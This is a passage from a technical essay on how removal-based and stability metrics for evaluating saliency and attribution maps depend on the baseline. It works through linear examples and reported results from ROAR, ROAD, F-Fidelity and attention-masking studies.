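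Saliency scores 1.0 under uniform noise for this image because every pixel with a positive weight is white and the only pixel with a negative weight, the first, is black, so wᵢ(xᵢ − ½) equals ½|wᵢ| for every pixel. If the first pixel were also white, its expected effect would be −2, and the four effects would be proportional to w. SmoothGrad and Gradient-times-Input would then both score 1.0, and Saliency would score −0.58.

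More generally, in an image with only black and white pixels, Saliency gives the correct size for every expected effect under uniform noise, so its only possible errors are in the sign. These errors are less frequent when the image has a high class score, because such an image tends to have bright pixels where the weights are positive and dark pixels where they are negative. Grey pixels also cause errors in size, since a mid-grey pixel can have a steep gradient but no expected effect.

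Gradient-times-Input has the opposite problem on dark images. It always scores black pixels 0, but they are among the most influential pixels when the baseline replaces them with noise. The two baselines are therefore likely to give quite different evaluations of the methods on images with a large black background, such as those in FashionMNIST.

### What the random draws add

The scores in the table compare each map with the expected falls. Drawing fresh noise for every subset moves the correlations closer to zero, and in this example it halves them. A uniform variable on [0, 1] has a variance of 1/12, so the random error in the fall for a subset has variance Σᵢ∈S wᵢ²/12. This averages 1.25 over the six pairs of pixels, while the variance of the expected falls between pairs is only 0.42. The map can therefore predict at most a quarter of the total variance, and every correlation is multiplied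 by √¼ = ½. Saliency goes from 1.0 to 0.5 and Gradient-times-Input from −0.2 to −0.1.

A perfect map can therefore have a μFidelity of 0.5. The ranking of the methods stays the same in this case, since all correlations shrink equally, but a score computed with fresh noise cannot be compared with one computed with zeros. If μFidelity is lower with a uniform baseline than with a zero baseline, the maps may fit the effects measured with the uniform baseline less well, or the noise may have lowered the highest score a map can reach.

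Averaging the output over several draws for each subset raises the maximum correlation again. In the example, ten draws reduce the error variance to 0.125 and allow correlations of up to 0.88, but they take ten times as much computation. A grid can also help if all pixels in a cell have similar weights and values, because their expected effects add up while the random errors partly cancel. With several hundred pixels in a cell, little of the error remains. If positive and negative weights alternate within a cell, the expected effects may cancel too, and the maximum correlation stays low.

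If all subsets share one noise image, the linear result has no random error, but it applies only to that draw, and scores can vary widely between draws. With the noise values (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4), Saliency scores 0.95. With (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.5), Saliency scores −0.18 and Gradient-times-Input scores 0.73, because the draw leaves the first pixel, which matters most, nearly black, as a zero baseline would. Averaging over many images evens this out if each image gets its own draw, but a single image's score is not very informative.

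### The best order for Deletion

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem for Deletion and Insertion. They also began with a linear model and asked which attribution methods reach the lowest possible Deletion area for a given baseline.

The pixel that Deletion removes first is missing from all d altered images, the next one from d − 1 of them, and so on. If uᵢ is the pixel removed at step i, the outputs add up to

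d·f(x) − Σᵢ (d − i + 1)·c_uᵢ

The total is smallest when the largest effects have the largest multipliers, so the best order is from highest cᵢ to lowest. With a zero baseline, cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ, and any map that ranks the pixels in this order is optimal. Picard and colleagues list Gradient-times-Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE as methods that do this. Occlusion replaces one pixel at a time and records the fall in the output. RISE, the method that Deletion was introduced with, averages the output over random masks that leave the pixel visible. For a linear model, this gives ½wᵢxᵢ plus a constant shared by all pixels. Their formula for Integrated Gradients has an extra factor of ½ (the gradient is constant along the line, so its average is w), but this doesn't change the order.

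Their other proposition is that Saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal when one adds uniform noise from [0, 1] to the removed pixels. They define Saliency as the signed gradient here, so for a linear model both maps equal w, and the stated order runs from the highest weight to the lowest.

This order appears to be the wrong way round. The noise has a mean of ½, so adding it to pixel i changes the output by +½wᵢ on average. Where the weight is positive, the output rises. The outputs now add up to

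d·f(x) + ½ Σᵢ (d − i + 1)·w_uᵢ

and the plus sign means that the lowest weights must come first. In the four-pixel example, starting with the highest weight takes the expected output from 6 to 7.5, 8.5, 9 and 7, with an area of 7.875. Starting with the lowest takes it to 4, 4.5, 5.5 and 7, with an area of 5.125. The order in the proposition gives the highest Deletion area instead of the lowest, and the map that would be optimal is −w, which no standard method returns.

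The argument that the choice of baseline decides which map is best still holds after the correction. The optimal map depends only on the weights under added noise, but on the products wᵢxᵢ under a zero baseline, so no map is optimal under both for every linear model and image. However, the proposition does not show that uniform noise favours Saliency or SmoothGrad.

It also describes adding noise to a pixel, which keeps the original value, whereas a uniform baseline usually means replacing the pixel with noise, which discards it. For replacement, the best order follows wᵢ(xᵢ − ½), which depends on the image again. In the four-pixel example, this happens to be the order of the absolute gradient, and the area is 2.875 for Saliency and 3.625 for Gradient-times-Input. With zeros, the areas were 3.25 for Saliency and 1.75 for Gradient-times-Input. So replacing pixels with uniform noise instead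 of zeros also reverses Deletion's ranking of the two methods, though for a reason the proposition doesn't cover.

Adding zero-mean noise would be no better. In a linear model, it leaves the expected output unchanged whichever pixels one selects, so all maps have the same expected area.

### Rankings on trained networks

Picard and colleagues computed Deletion for over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 network, using more than 2,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and the default Xplique library settings for all methods. They repeated the calculation with 11 baselines, replacing the deleted pixels with a different baseline each time. The baselines were zero, the mean and median colour of the dataset, uniform and Gaussian noise, a random colour, the average colour of the image itself, pixels shuffled within the image or within a small area, and two that scramble parts of the image's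 frequency spectrum.

Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods under Deletion changed considerably with the baseline. It was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, where they tested nine baselines. Insertion gave steadier rankings, especially on the ResNet50, but they attribute this to how the network handles images far from its training data, not to better measurement. They also tested Symmetric Relevance Gain, which subtracts the Deletion score from the Insertion score and which Blücher and colleagues had proposed to make rankings consistent across baselines. In a test with ten baselines and twelve methods, its rankings still changed with the baseline.

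A change in rank can come from a very small change in score. In a later comparison on a vision transformer, by Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, the ranking is much more stable. They report Deletion separately for black, mean-colour and blurred replacement images, on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Of the ten methods and variants in their table for the predicted class, only two change places, and their scores differ by just 0.0003 when they do. Integrated Gradients is ahead of Grad-CAM under all three baselines:

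| Deletion area (lower is better) | Black | Mean colour | Blurred image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.175 | 0.227 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 | 0.280 | 0.323 |

The range of baselines probably explains the disagreement. The type of network does not, since Picard and colleagues found unstable rankings on a vision transformer too. Black, mean colour and blur all replace a region with something smooth, so a study that used only these three could easily miss the effect of noise or shuffled pixels. The set of methods also differs. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM have very different scores on this network, so a moderate change in the baseline would not reverse their order, while methods with nearly equal scores can easily change places.

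The two studies are compatible if rankings are stable across similar baselines and between methods with clearly different scores. Neither study supports the idea that a single baseline is enough. Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that baselines can introduce artefacts into automatic metrics. They report μFidelity for both zeros and uniform noise, which at least makes a strong dependence on the baseline visible.

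### When the method and the metric share a reference

For a linear model, Integrated Gradients with reference x′ returns w ⊙ (x − x′), and the perfect map for μFidelity is w ⊙ (x − x₀). If x′ = x₀, Integrated Gradients scores 1 for every linear model and every image on which the score is defined. In the four-pixel example, Integrated Gradients with a black reference scores 1.0 under zeros and −0.2 under uniform noise. With a mid-grey reference, it scores −0.2 under zeros and 1.0 under uniform noise. Comparing Integrated Gradients with another method under one baseline therefore partly tests whether the Integrated Gradients reference matches that baseline.

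In a real network, the match between baselines guarantees less, because completeness only covers replacing the whole image. When smaller sets of pixels are replaced, interactions between pixels can still make a map score badly. The comparison is therefore still informative, but Integrated Gradients starts with an advantage that Saliency and SmoothGrad cannot have, because they use no reference.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several reference images for Integrated Gradients on 1,000 correctly classified images, removing the highest-scoring pixels by either setting them to the mean or blurring them. References drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others. A blurred reference also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring, which hints that a test can favour references that resemble its method of removal.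 The article leaves to future work whether a uniform reference would do better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise.

Other methods have a reference too, even when users don't choose one. Gradient-times-Input estimates the effect of setting pixels to zero, so its reference is always zero. Occlusion and RISE both run the network on images with some pixels replaced. If they use the metric's own baseline, they test the network in much the same way as the metric does, so they are unlikely to score poorly.

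The overlap is even greater when a method uses a removal test to build its map. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, compute Integrated Gradients for five to ten reference images and combine the resulting maps. For each map, they count how many of the highest-scoring pixels they have to mask before the network's output falls by half, and they give more weight to maps with lower counts. They then evaluate the combined map with Deletion, which also masks the highest-scoring pixels and gives a better score when the output falls quickly. On a ResNet50, their method has a Deletion area of 0.029, compared with 0.045 for Expected Gradients, which weights all references equally.

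Some of this improvement is built in, because the method gives more weight to references that do well on nearly the same test. Tran and colleagues also measured how much the highest-scoring pixels overlap with the outline of the object, which the weighting does not use directly. This overlap increased from 0.390 to 0.447 on the same network. This evidence is more independent, but it assumes that the network relies on the object and not on the background.

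Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to produce maps with good Deletion and Insertion scores. They acknowledge that these scores are only a proxy for the quality of an explanation and are sensitive to the choice of replacement image. Optimising a metric is legitimate, but a good score on that metric then mainly shows that the optimisation worked. They also evaluated their maps with two measures that they had not used as training objectives.

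### Zero can be black, grey or the average colour

Pixel values are usually converted before an image enters a network, so a zero baseline can represent different colours depending on the conversion.

If the program only divides the stored pixel values by 255, the inputs run from 0 to 1 and 0 is black. Some pipelines rescale the range to [−1, 1], where 0 is mid-grey. Many others subtract each colour channel's training-set mean and divide by its standard deviation, so 0 is the average colour. With the values commonly used for ImageNet, the red channel has a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229, so black has a red value of (0 − 0.485)/0.229, or about −2.1.

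Uniform noise has the same problem. If a metric draws noise from [0, 1] and inserts it after this last conversion, the red values run from 0.485 to 0.714 on the original scale. The noise forms a pale, low-contrast pattern whose average is not mid-grey. The linear result still holds, but the ½ in w ⊙ (x − ½) is in the network's units and corresponds to a red value of about 0.6 on the original scale.

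The conversion also changes some of the maps. If the network's input is (x − m)/s, the gradient with respect to this input is s times the gradient with respect to the original pixel. Gradient-times-Input then returns w ⊙ (x − m), so its implicit reference is the average colour instead of black. Subtracting m doesn't affect Saliency, and dividing by s only rescales its scores within each colour channel. With m = ½, the Gradient-times-Input map in the four-pixel example becomes (2, 1.5, 1, 0.5). This map scores 1.0 if the metric replaces pixels with 0 in the network's units, and −0.2 if the metric replaces them with black. A paper could describe either test as "Gradient-times-Input, zero baseline".

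In Schinagl and colleagues' results for the predicted class, the Deletion areas of the ten methods are between 6 and 13% higher with the mean colour than with black. The order of the methods hardly changes, so a comparison within one paper would have come out almost the same. But the difference is larger than the gap between many neighbouring methods in their table, so it could easily mislead someone comparing scores from different papers. A paper that reports a zero baseline should also specify which colour zero was. Picard and colleagues at least list zero and the mean colour of the dataset as separate baselines.

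### Different baselines, different questions

The linear case suggests that removal metrics can disagree without being arbitrary, because each baseline corresponds to a different reasonable question about the model. The effect wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) is the contribution of a pixel having the value xᵢ instead of x₀ᵢ. With a black baseline, it measures how much the light at that point contributed to the score. With uniform noise, it measures how much the score depends on knowing the pixel's value, if every brightness was equally likely beforehand. With the mean colour, it compares the pixel with a typical one.

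The empty middle of a handwritten zero shows why someone might want more than one baseline. Replacing its black pixels with black changes nothing, so a black baseline can never show that they matter, while replacing them with noise may have a large effect. Neither result is false, but in other fields one baseline may be plainly unsuitable. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar, where a value of zero would mean a fatal condition, not a missing measurement. The article concludes that every baseline contains an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

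On this view, it is fine for Integrated Gradients to share its reference with the metric. If someone wants to know what each pixel contributed relative to black, a good metric should give a high score to a map computed relative to black. But that score does not show that Integrated Gradients is better than Saliency in general. Saliency describes the effect of small changes to the image, and when it scores well under uniform noise, that may be because the image happens to fit the weights.

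The defence works only if the question is chosen before the baseline. Papers often use zeros because a library does so by default, without explaining why black, or whatever colour zero stands for, is the right comparison. Averaging the scores from several baselines doesn't solve this, since the average corresponds to no particular question and depends on which baselines are included. The linear model also leaves out a practical difficulty. It responds to noise in the same way as to any other input, but a trained network may respond to a patch of noise or a black square as an unfamiliar object. The fall in the output then no longer measures only what the missing pixels contributed.

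## Removing pixels without producing unnatural images

Removing pixels often makes an image unlike the training data (out-of-distribution), and the model's output can fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50, trained on images altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it.

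Removing far fewer pixels also lowers accuracy. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) set random pixels to zero in images from CIFAR-100, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in 100 classes. A ResNet's accuracy fell from 73% to 57% with 5% of the pixels removed, and to 42% with 10% removed.

The artificial detail added by Deletion is a more serious problem because it differs between maps. Deletion on a raw gradient map scatters black pixels that create many small edges, while Deletion on a Grad-CAM map produces a compact black patch with one outline. A map can therefore get a good score by selecting pixels whose removal adds edges that disrupt the network's prediction.

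### Where Insertion and Deletion get their scores

Picard and colleagues measured how far images move from the training data during Deletion and Insertion. At each step, they compared the network's internal activations for the altered image with those for its nearest neighbour in the training set. They report that about 80% of the Insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, while most of the Deletion score comes from images still close to the training data. The 80% seems to be partly a cut-off they chose to mark most of the area under each curve, so it may be safer to read it as "most" than as an exact share.

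Steps where the model's output is high contribute most to the area under both the Deletion and Insertion curves. In Deletion, these steps come at the start, when the photograph is nearly intact. In Insertion, a good map makes the output recover while much of the image is still blank. Picard and colleagues think that Insertion favours maps that bring the image back towards the training data in the fewest steps, whatever the baseline. This would explain Insertion's steadier rankings.

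The result for Deletion is less reassuring than it looks, because Picard and colleagues measured shares of the whole area under the curve, while the ranking of methods depends on the differences between curves. All curves start from the same output, so the area near the start does little to separate the methods. The differences could still arise mainly in later steps, when many pixels are gone.

They also compared how much information different baselines remove, measured by how small the logits become, and how far each baseline pushes images from the training data. The existing baselines that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data, and none did well on both measures. A blank image should give all classes nearly the same score, but a ResNet50 confidently predicted particular classes for most images that contained only the baseline. Deletion therefore usually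 ends, and Insertion usually starts, with an image for which the model still confidently predicts a class.

### Training a new network after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the altered images familiar by training on them. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has three steps.

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
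3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and average.

A lower accuracy after retraining means a better attribution method. ROAR evaluates a method on a whole dataset, so it cannot score a single map. Hooker and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), with a random ranking and an edge detector as controls.

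The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than the random ranking, and SmoothGrad was often worse than the plain gradient. Two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over the noisy copies, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

The poor results are probably due largely to the signs of the scores. Hooker and colleagues sorted signed scores from highest to lowest, so removing the top 90% leaves the pixels with the most negative scores, and the network may be very sensitive to those. They also trained networks on only the top 10% of pixels, so the two ends of each ranking can be compared. The table gives the accuracies on Birdsnap, where a network trained on intact images reaches 66.65%.

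| Ranking | Only the highest-scoring 10% kept | Only the lowest-scoring 10% kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| Gradient, signed | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 62.6 | 60.3 |
| SmoothGrad, signed | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 55.0 | 9.2 |

With the signed maps, a tenth of the pixels from either end of the order gives much higher accuracy than a random tenth, so these maps do identify informative pixels but place them at both ends. Squaring the gradient before sorting gives the same order as Saliency, and Hooker and colleagues found that this order was slightly better than random. The worse-than-random result therefore applies to the signed gradient and not to Saliency.

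The positions of the missing pixels can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) call this class information leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If a map follows the outline of a bird exactly, removing the highest-scoring pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The new network can learn to classify the holes, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score even though it is precise.

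Song, Cha and Seo (2023) describe a different problem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They processed finished maps without using the model or the data. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that this cannot add information about the model, yet the ROAR scores often improved. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to a bias towards blurry masks, which they observed on three image datasets. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar case on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100. Grad-CAM did slightly better than a method called InputIBA, but the two did about equally well after the InputIBA maps were smoothed.

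The likely reason is that a smooth map removes pixels in patches, which destroys more information per pixel than removing scattered ones, even if the map selects them badly. Yeh and colleagues removed square patches for the same reason. Removing patches may also have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects. Random patches would have been a fairer control for these two methods than random pixels.

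Smoothing can also improve a map by averaging out noise, which makes the existing information easier to use even though smoothing adds no information about the model. Song and colleagues conclude only that a better ROAR ranking does not by itself show that a map contains more information about the model.

### Filling the gaps with plausible pixels

Rong and colleagues made the removed pixels less conspicuous with noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours with a linear formula and adds some noise. To test this, they trained a second network to tell filled pixels from original ones in CIFAR-10 images. This was much harder than with a fixed replacement colour, so a classifier can learn much less from the shape of the removed region.

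With this filling, the rankings of eight attribution methods were also more consistent across different ways of running the evaluation. Results with and without retraining were similar enough that Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. The resulting method, ROAD (remove and debias), leaves the original network unchanged.

Song and colleagues found the association with blurriness in ROAD as well. This is unsurprising because ROAD fills in removed pixels linearly from their neighbours. A removed pixel between neighbours of 0.4 and 0.6 becomes about 0.5, which is probably close to its original value, so removing scattered pixels hardly changes the image. The middle of a large patch is much harder to restore. ROAD is therefore likely to favour Grad-CAM over a scattered gradient map even when the pixels in both matter equally to the network.

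Generative models can fill in large regions with realistic content, which is called inpainting. The resulting images look natural, but inpainting can put back the evidence that the test should remove. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. A correct map highlights the snow, so Deletion removes it first. The generative model then fills the gap with new snow, so the network's output stays high and the correct map gets a bad score. A map that wrongly highlights the dog does no worse, because the generative model may replace the dog with more snow.

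In another example from Picard and colleagues, one method selected random pixels and another selected a structured region. The generative model produced images with the same content from both, and the Deletion scores were identical. The score therefore depends on what the generative model can reconstruct from the remaining pixels.

Inpainting is a sensible way to test how the output would change if the removed region had contained something else that fits the rest of the picture. In a snowy landscape, the replacement is usually more snow, so we have to remove the snow to test whether the network relies on it, even if the picture then looks less natural.

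### A blank image for each network

Picard and colleagues therefore looked for an image that is blank from the network's point of view, whatever a person would see in it. They start from the penultimate layer, whose activations h(x) the last layer turns into class scores, and search for an image that makes all of them zero:

x₀ = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)), with φ chosen to minimise ‖h(x₀)‖²

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which builds an image out of waves. The search fixes the strength r of each wave at its average in the dataset, so the image has a natural mix of coarse and fine detail. It changes only the phases φ, which determine where the waves peak. If it succeeds, the class scores equal the constants in the last layer, so they contain no evidence from the image.

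This baseline removed more information than the existing ones while staying closer to the training data. Part of this advantage follows from the condition h(x₀) = 0, which directly reduces the logits used to measure the removal of information. The condition also bounds the distance to the training data, because the nearest training image is then the one with the smallest activations. Picard and colleagues also measured the images halfway through Deletion, which are a harder test because they combine parts of the photograph with parts of the baseline.

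The problem is non-convex, so the optimiser can stop at a poor solution without reaching zero. Each network also needs its own baseline, and the baseline images for nine ImageNet networks looked very different. A comparison between networks would therefore use a different replacement for each.

Requiring zero activations also does not determine a single baseline. Suppose that w·x in the four-pixel example is the only activation in the penultimate layer, with w = (−4, 3, 2, 1) and x = (0, 1, 1, 1) as before. A black image and the image (½, 0, ½, 1) both give zero activation. Changing the baseline from the first to the second changes the effects of the four pixels from 0, 3, 2 and 1 to 2, 3, 1 and 0. The μFidelity of Gradient-times-Input then falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and that of Saliency rises from −0.2 to 0.8, which reverses the ranking of the two methods. Fixing the wave strengths narrows the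 choice of baseline but may still leave more than one image.

### Subtracting Deletion from Insertion

Symmetric relevance gain still uses the ordinary baselines, but it subtracts the Deletion score from the Insertion score, so an artefact that raises or lowers both curves by the same amount cancels out.

In a linear model, this cannot remove the dependence on the baseline. As in the four-pixel example, the two areas have the same sum for every map. For a fixed baseline x₀ this sum is f(x) + f(x₀), so

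Insertion − Deletion = f(x) + f(x₀) − 2 · Deletion

The first two terms are the same for all maps, so the difference ranks the maps exactly as Deletion does. In the four-pixel example with a zero baseline, Gradient-times-Input scores 2.5 and Saliency scores −0.5. With uniform noise and expected outputs, Gradient-times-Input scores −0.25 and Saliency scores 1.25.

In a real network the sum is not fixed, so the subtraction could help. Blücher and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and found more stable rankings. Picard and colleagues ran a wider test and still found a strong dependence on the baseline. They think the results differ because Blücher and colleagues used baselines that remove relatively little information and keep the images closer to the training data. The subtraction may therefore be useful among similar baselines that remove little information, but the network still processes the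 same unnatural images as in Deletion and Insertion.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

F-Fidelity, by Zheng and colleagues, also trains on altered images, but it removes pixels at random instead of by attribution score, so the shape of the gaps cannot reveal the class.

1. Copy the classifier and fine-tune the copy on images with up to 10% of their content randomly removed.
2. Compute the map and select a share of the highest-scoring pixels, from 5 to 95% of the image.
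3. Remove a random half of the selected pixels, or fewer if half would be more than 10% of the image. Run the copy on the result, and average over 50 random draws.
4. Record how much the accuracy falls. Do the same for the lowest-scoring pixels, where a good map should cause only a small fall.

For example, the test removes half of a selection that covers 20% of the image, and a fifth of one that covers 50%. In both cases, 10% of the image is missing, as in the fine-tuning.

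To test F-Fidelity on maps with a known order, Zheng and colleagues mixed 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% random noise into a map, assuming that more noise makes it worse. The table gives the Spearman correlation between this order and each metric's ranking when the highest-scoring pixels are removed from a ResNet's input. The signs are adjusted so that 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one. R-Fidelity is an earlier method that also removes random parts of the selection, but without fine-tuning the network. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

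| Metric | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ordinary removal mostly gave the noisier Grad-CAM maps better scores. This fits the out-of-distribution objection, because noise scatters the removed pixels, which makes the image less natural. ROAR reversed the order almost completely, which Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to leakage. The reversal is hard to reconcile with the preference for blurry masks, since adding noise makes a map less smooth. Leakage and blurriness may affect ROAR in opposite directions, and the balance may depend on the dataset and the map.

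R-Fidelity, which uses the original network, does as well as F-Fidelity in three of the four columns. Much of the improvement over ordinary removal therefore seems to come from removing random parts of the selection. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100.

Recognising added noise is also easier than comparing different methods. Zheng and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with Saliency on Tiny ImageNet, and Grad-CAM did better on both parts of the test. Removing the pixels Grad-CAM scored highest reduced accuracy by 0.229, compared with 0.202 for Saliency. Removing the pixels it scored lowest reduced accuracy by 0.055, compared with 0.105 for Saliency.

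The random masks may favor Grad-CAM, because they match the number of missing pixels in the test but not their arrangement. If a Grad-CAM map selects a compact fifth of the image, the test removes half of the pixels in that region and none elsewhere. In fine-tuning, the same number of missing pixels would usually be spread over the whole image. The test images for a compact map therefore differ more from the fine-tuning images than those for a scattered map do, which could explain some of Grad-CAM's lead.

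Zheng and colleagues suggest first measuring how accuracy changes when random parts of the input are missing. If it hardly changes, ordinary removal may be good enough. In a test with a text classifier, removing 10% of the words lowered accuracy only from 82.5% to 79.8%, and ordinary removal ranked the noisy maps perfectly.

### Whether the test still concerns the original network

ROAR and F-Fidelity evaluate one network's maps by running another network, whereas ROAD, inpainting, the optimised baseline and symmetric relevance gain use the original network with its weights unchanged.

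Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been unimportant, or the image may contain the same information elsewhere. In the husky example, ROAR uses a correct map to remove the snow from the training images. The new network can then learn to recognise the dog, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score, even though it correctly showed that the original network relied entirely on snow.

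The same difficulty appears in the artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues built to show why retraining is necessary. Four of its 16 features contain a weak signal that determines the class, and all 16 contain a shared random disturbance about ten times as strong. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that have no signal. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, which made this order look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

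But the original model does use those 12 features. A least-squares fit gives them weights because they help subtract the disturbance from the other four. Setting them to a constant leaves part of the disturbance in the output, so the fall in accuracy reflects how the original model works. The retrained model learns to cancel the disturbance with the four remaining features. ROAR correctly shows that the 12 features are unnecessary for the task, but a map that gave them high scores could accurately describe the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that ROAR indicates how well a method finds a dataset's key features more than how well it explains a particular model.

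Fine-tuning changes the network less than retraining from scratch. On intact CIFAR-100 images, the ResNet's accuracy fell only from 73.23% to 73.10%, although a vision transformer lost more than three percentage points. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network still uses the same pixels. Zheng and colleagues also compared individual predictions and found that the fine-tuned copy agreed less with the original when they masked a larger share of pixels during fine-tuning. Grad-CAM maps of the two networks looked similar in a few examples, but this is weak evidence because people judged them by eye.

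One could avoid the problem by training a network with random masks before deployment and then explaining that network. The test and the maps would then concern the same model, though masking might reduce its accuracy. This doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

### Removing patches inside a transformer

Vision transformers also allow patches of an image to be removed by attention masking. In each layer, the patches exchange information through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each patch takes from the others. Masking excludes a patch from this exchange, so its content cannot affect the output. This requires no replacement colour and leaves the model's learned parameters unchanged.

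*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares attention masking with three fixed replacements on breast MRI scans. The dataset has 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant. The researchers used 792 for training and 116 for testing. Their classifier, a transformer that processes each scan slice by slice, was 57% accurate. The study covers seven saliency map methods, but it compares the replacements only on the five that produce a separate map for each class.

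The table gives the Deletion areas for a random ranking and four of these methods (lower is better). It leaves out the fifth, GMAR, because the paper reports two different values for it under attention masking. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
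| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM is only 0.008 better than random, and the confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, the gap is 0.176 and the intervals are far apart. Someone who tested only black patches might conclude that Grad-CAM explains nothing about this network.

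Poolpol and colleagues normalised the scans to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and used −10 for black and +10 for white, both outside the range of the test scans. The areas obtained with black are all close to ⅓, the average over three classes for a network that gives every image the same output. The black patches probably overwhelmed the network after a few steps, whichever ones the map selected. Replacing patches with the darkest value in the scan gives a gap of 0.153, nearly as large as with attention masking. The main problem therefore seems to have been that −10 was so extreme, and a realistic dark value might be good enough for a network without attention.

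In this table, the order of the four methods hardly changes with the replacement, although Poolpol and colleagues write that the rankings depend strongly on it. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are always the top two, with at most 0.010 between them, and HiResCAM is always last. The replacement does change how far the methods are from the random ranking. Including a random map makes it possible to detect this with little extra computation, whereas the order of the methods alone would not show that black patches had made the test almost useless.

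Attention masking can also produce unfamiliar inputs. It adds no artificial colour, but a transformer trained on complete images was not trained with half of the patches missing. The larger gap to the random ranking suggests that the test has become more informative, but this result comes from one moderately accurate network and 116 test scans. Attention masking can't be used on the convolutional networks in most comparisons of Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, because they have no attention to mask.

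## Rank-based stability for nearby inputs

Stability tests mostly avoid unnatural images because they change each pixel slightly instead of replacing some entirely. Their premise is that nearly identical images should get nearly identical maps. Serrurier and colleagues measure rank stability in four steps.

1. Compute the map g(x) of a test image x.
2. Draw random points in a ball around x. The radius is 0.3 for FashionMNIST and CelebA, and 0.15 for ImageNet and the cat and dog photographs.
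3. Compute the map at each point and its Spearman correlation ρ with g(x).
4. Average 1 − ρ over the points.

For n random steps δⱼ, none longer than the radius, the formula is

Rank stability(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ (1 − ρ(g(x), g(x + δⱼ)))

Lower scores are better, despite the metric's name. A score of 0 means that every nearby map ranks the pixels in the same order as the original map, 1 means that the orders are unrelated, and 2 means that they are reversed.

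The radius is hard to interpret because Serrurier and colleagues don't say how they measure the length of a step. A FashionMNIST picture has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. If 0.3 is the Euclidean length of the whole step, a typical pixel changes by about 0.011, or less than three of the 256 grey levels. If 0.3 is the limit for each pixel, a typical pixel changes by 0.17, or 44 grey levels. For the photographs, they used the standard ResNet preprocessing without scaling the values to between 0 and 1. If this means the values span about 255 units, a step of 0.15 changes each pixel by at most a sixth of a grey level, which is less than the rounding error in an ordinary image file.

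### From distances to ranks

Serrurier and colleagues adapted the measure from Yeh and colleagues, who had defined the max-sensitivity of a map as the largest change within a radius r:

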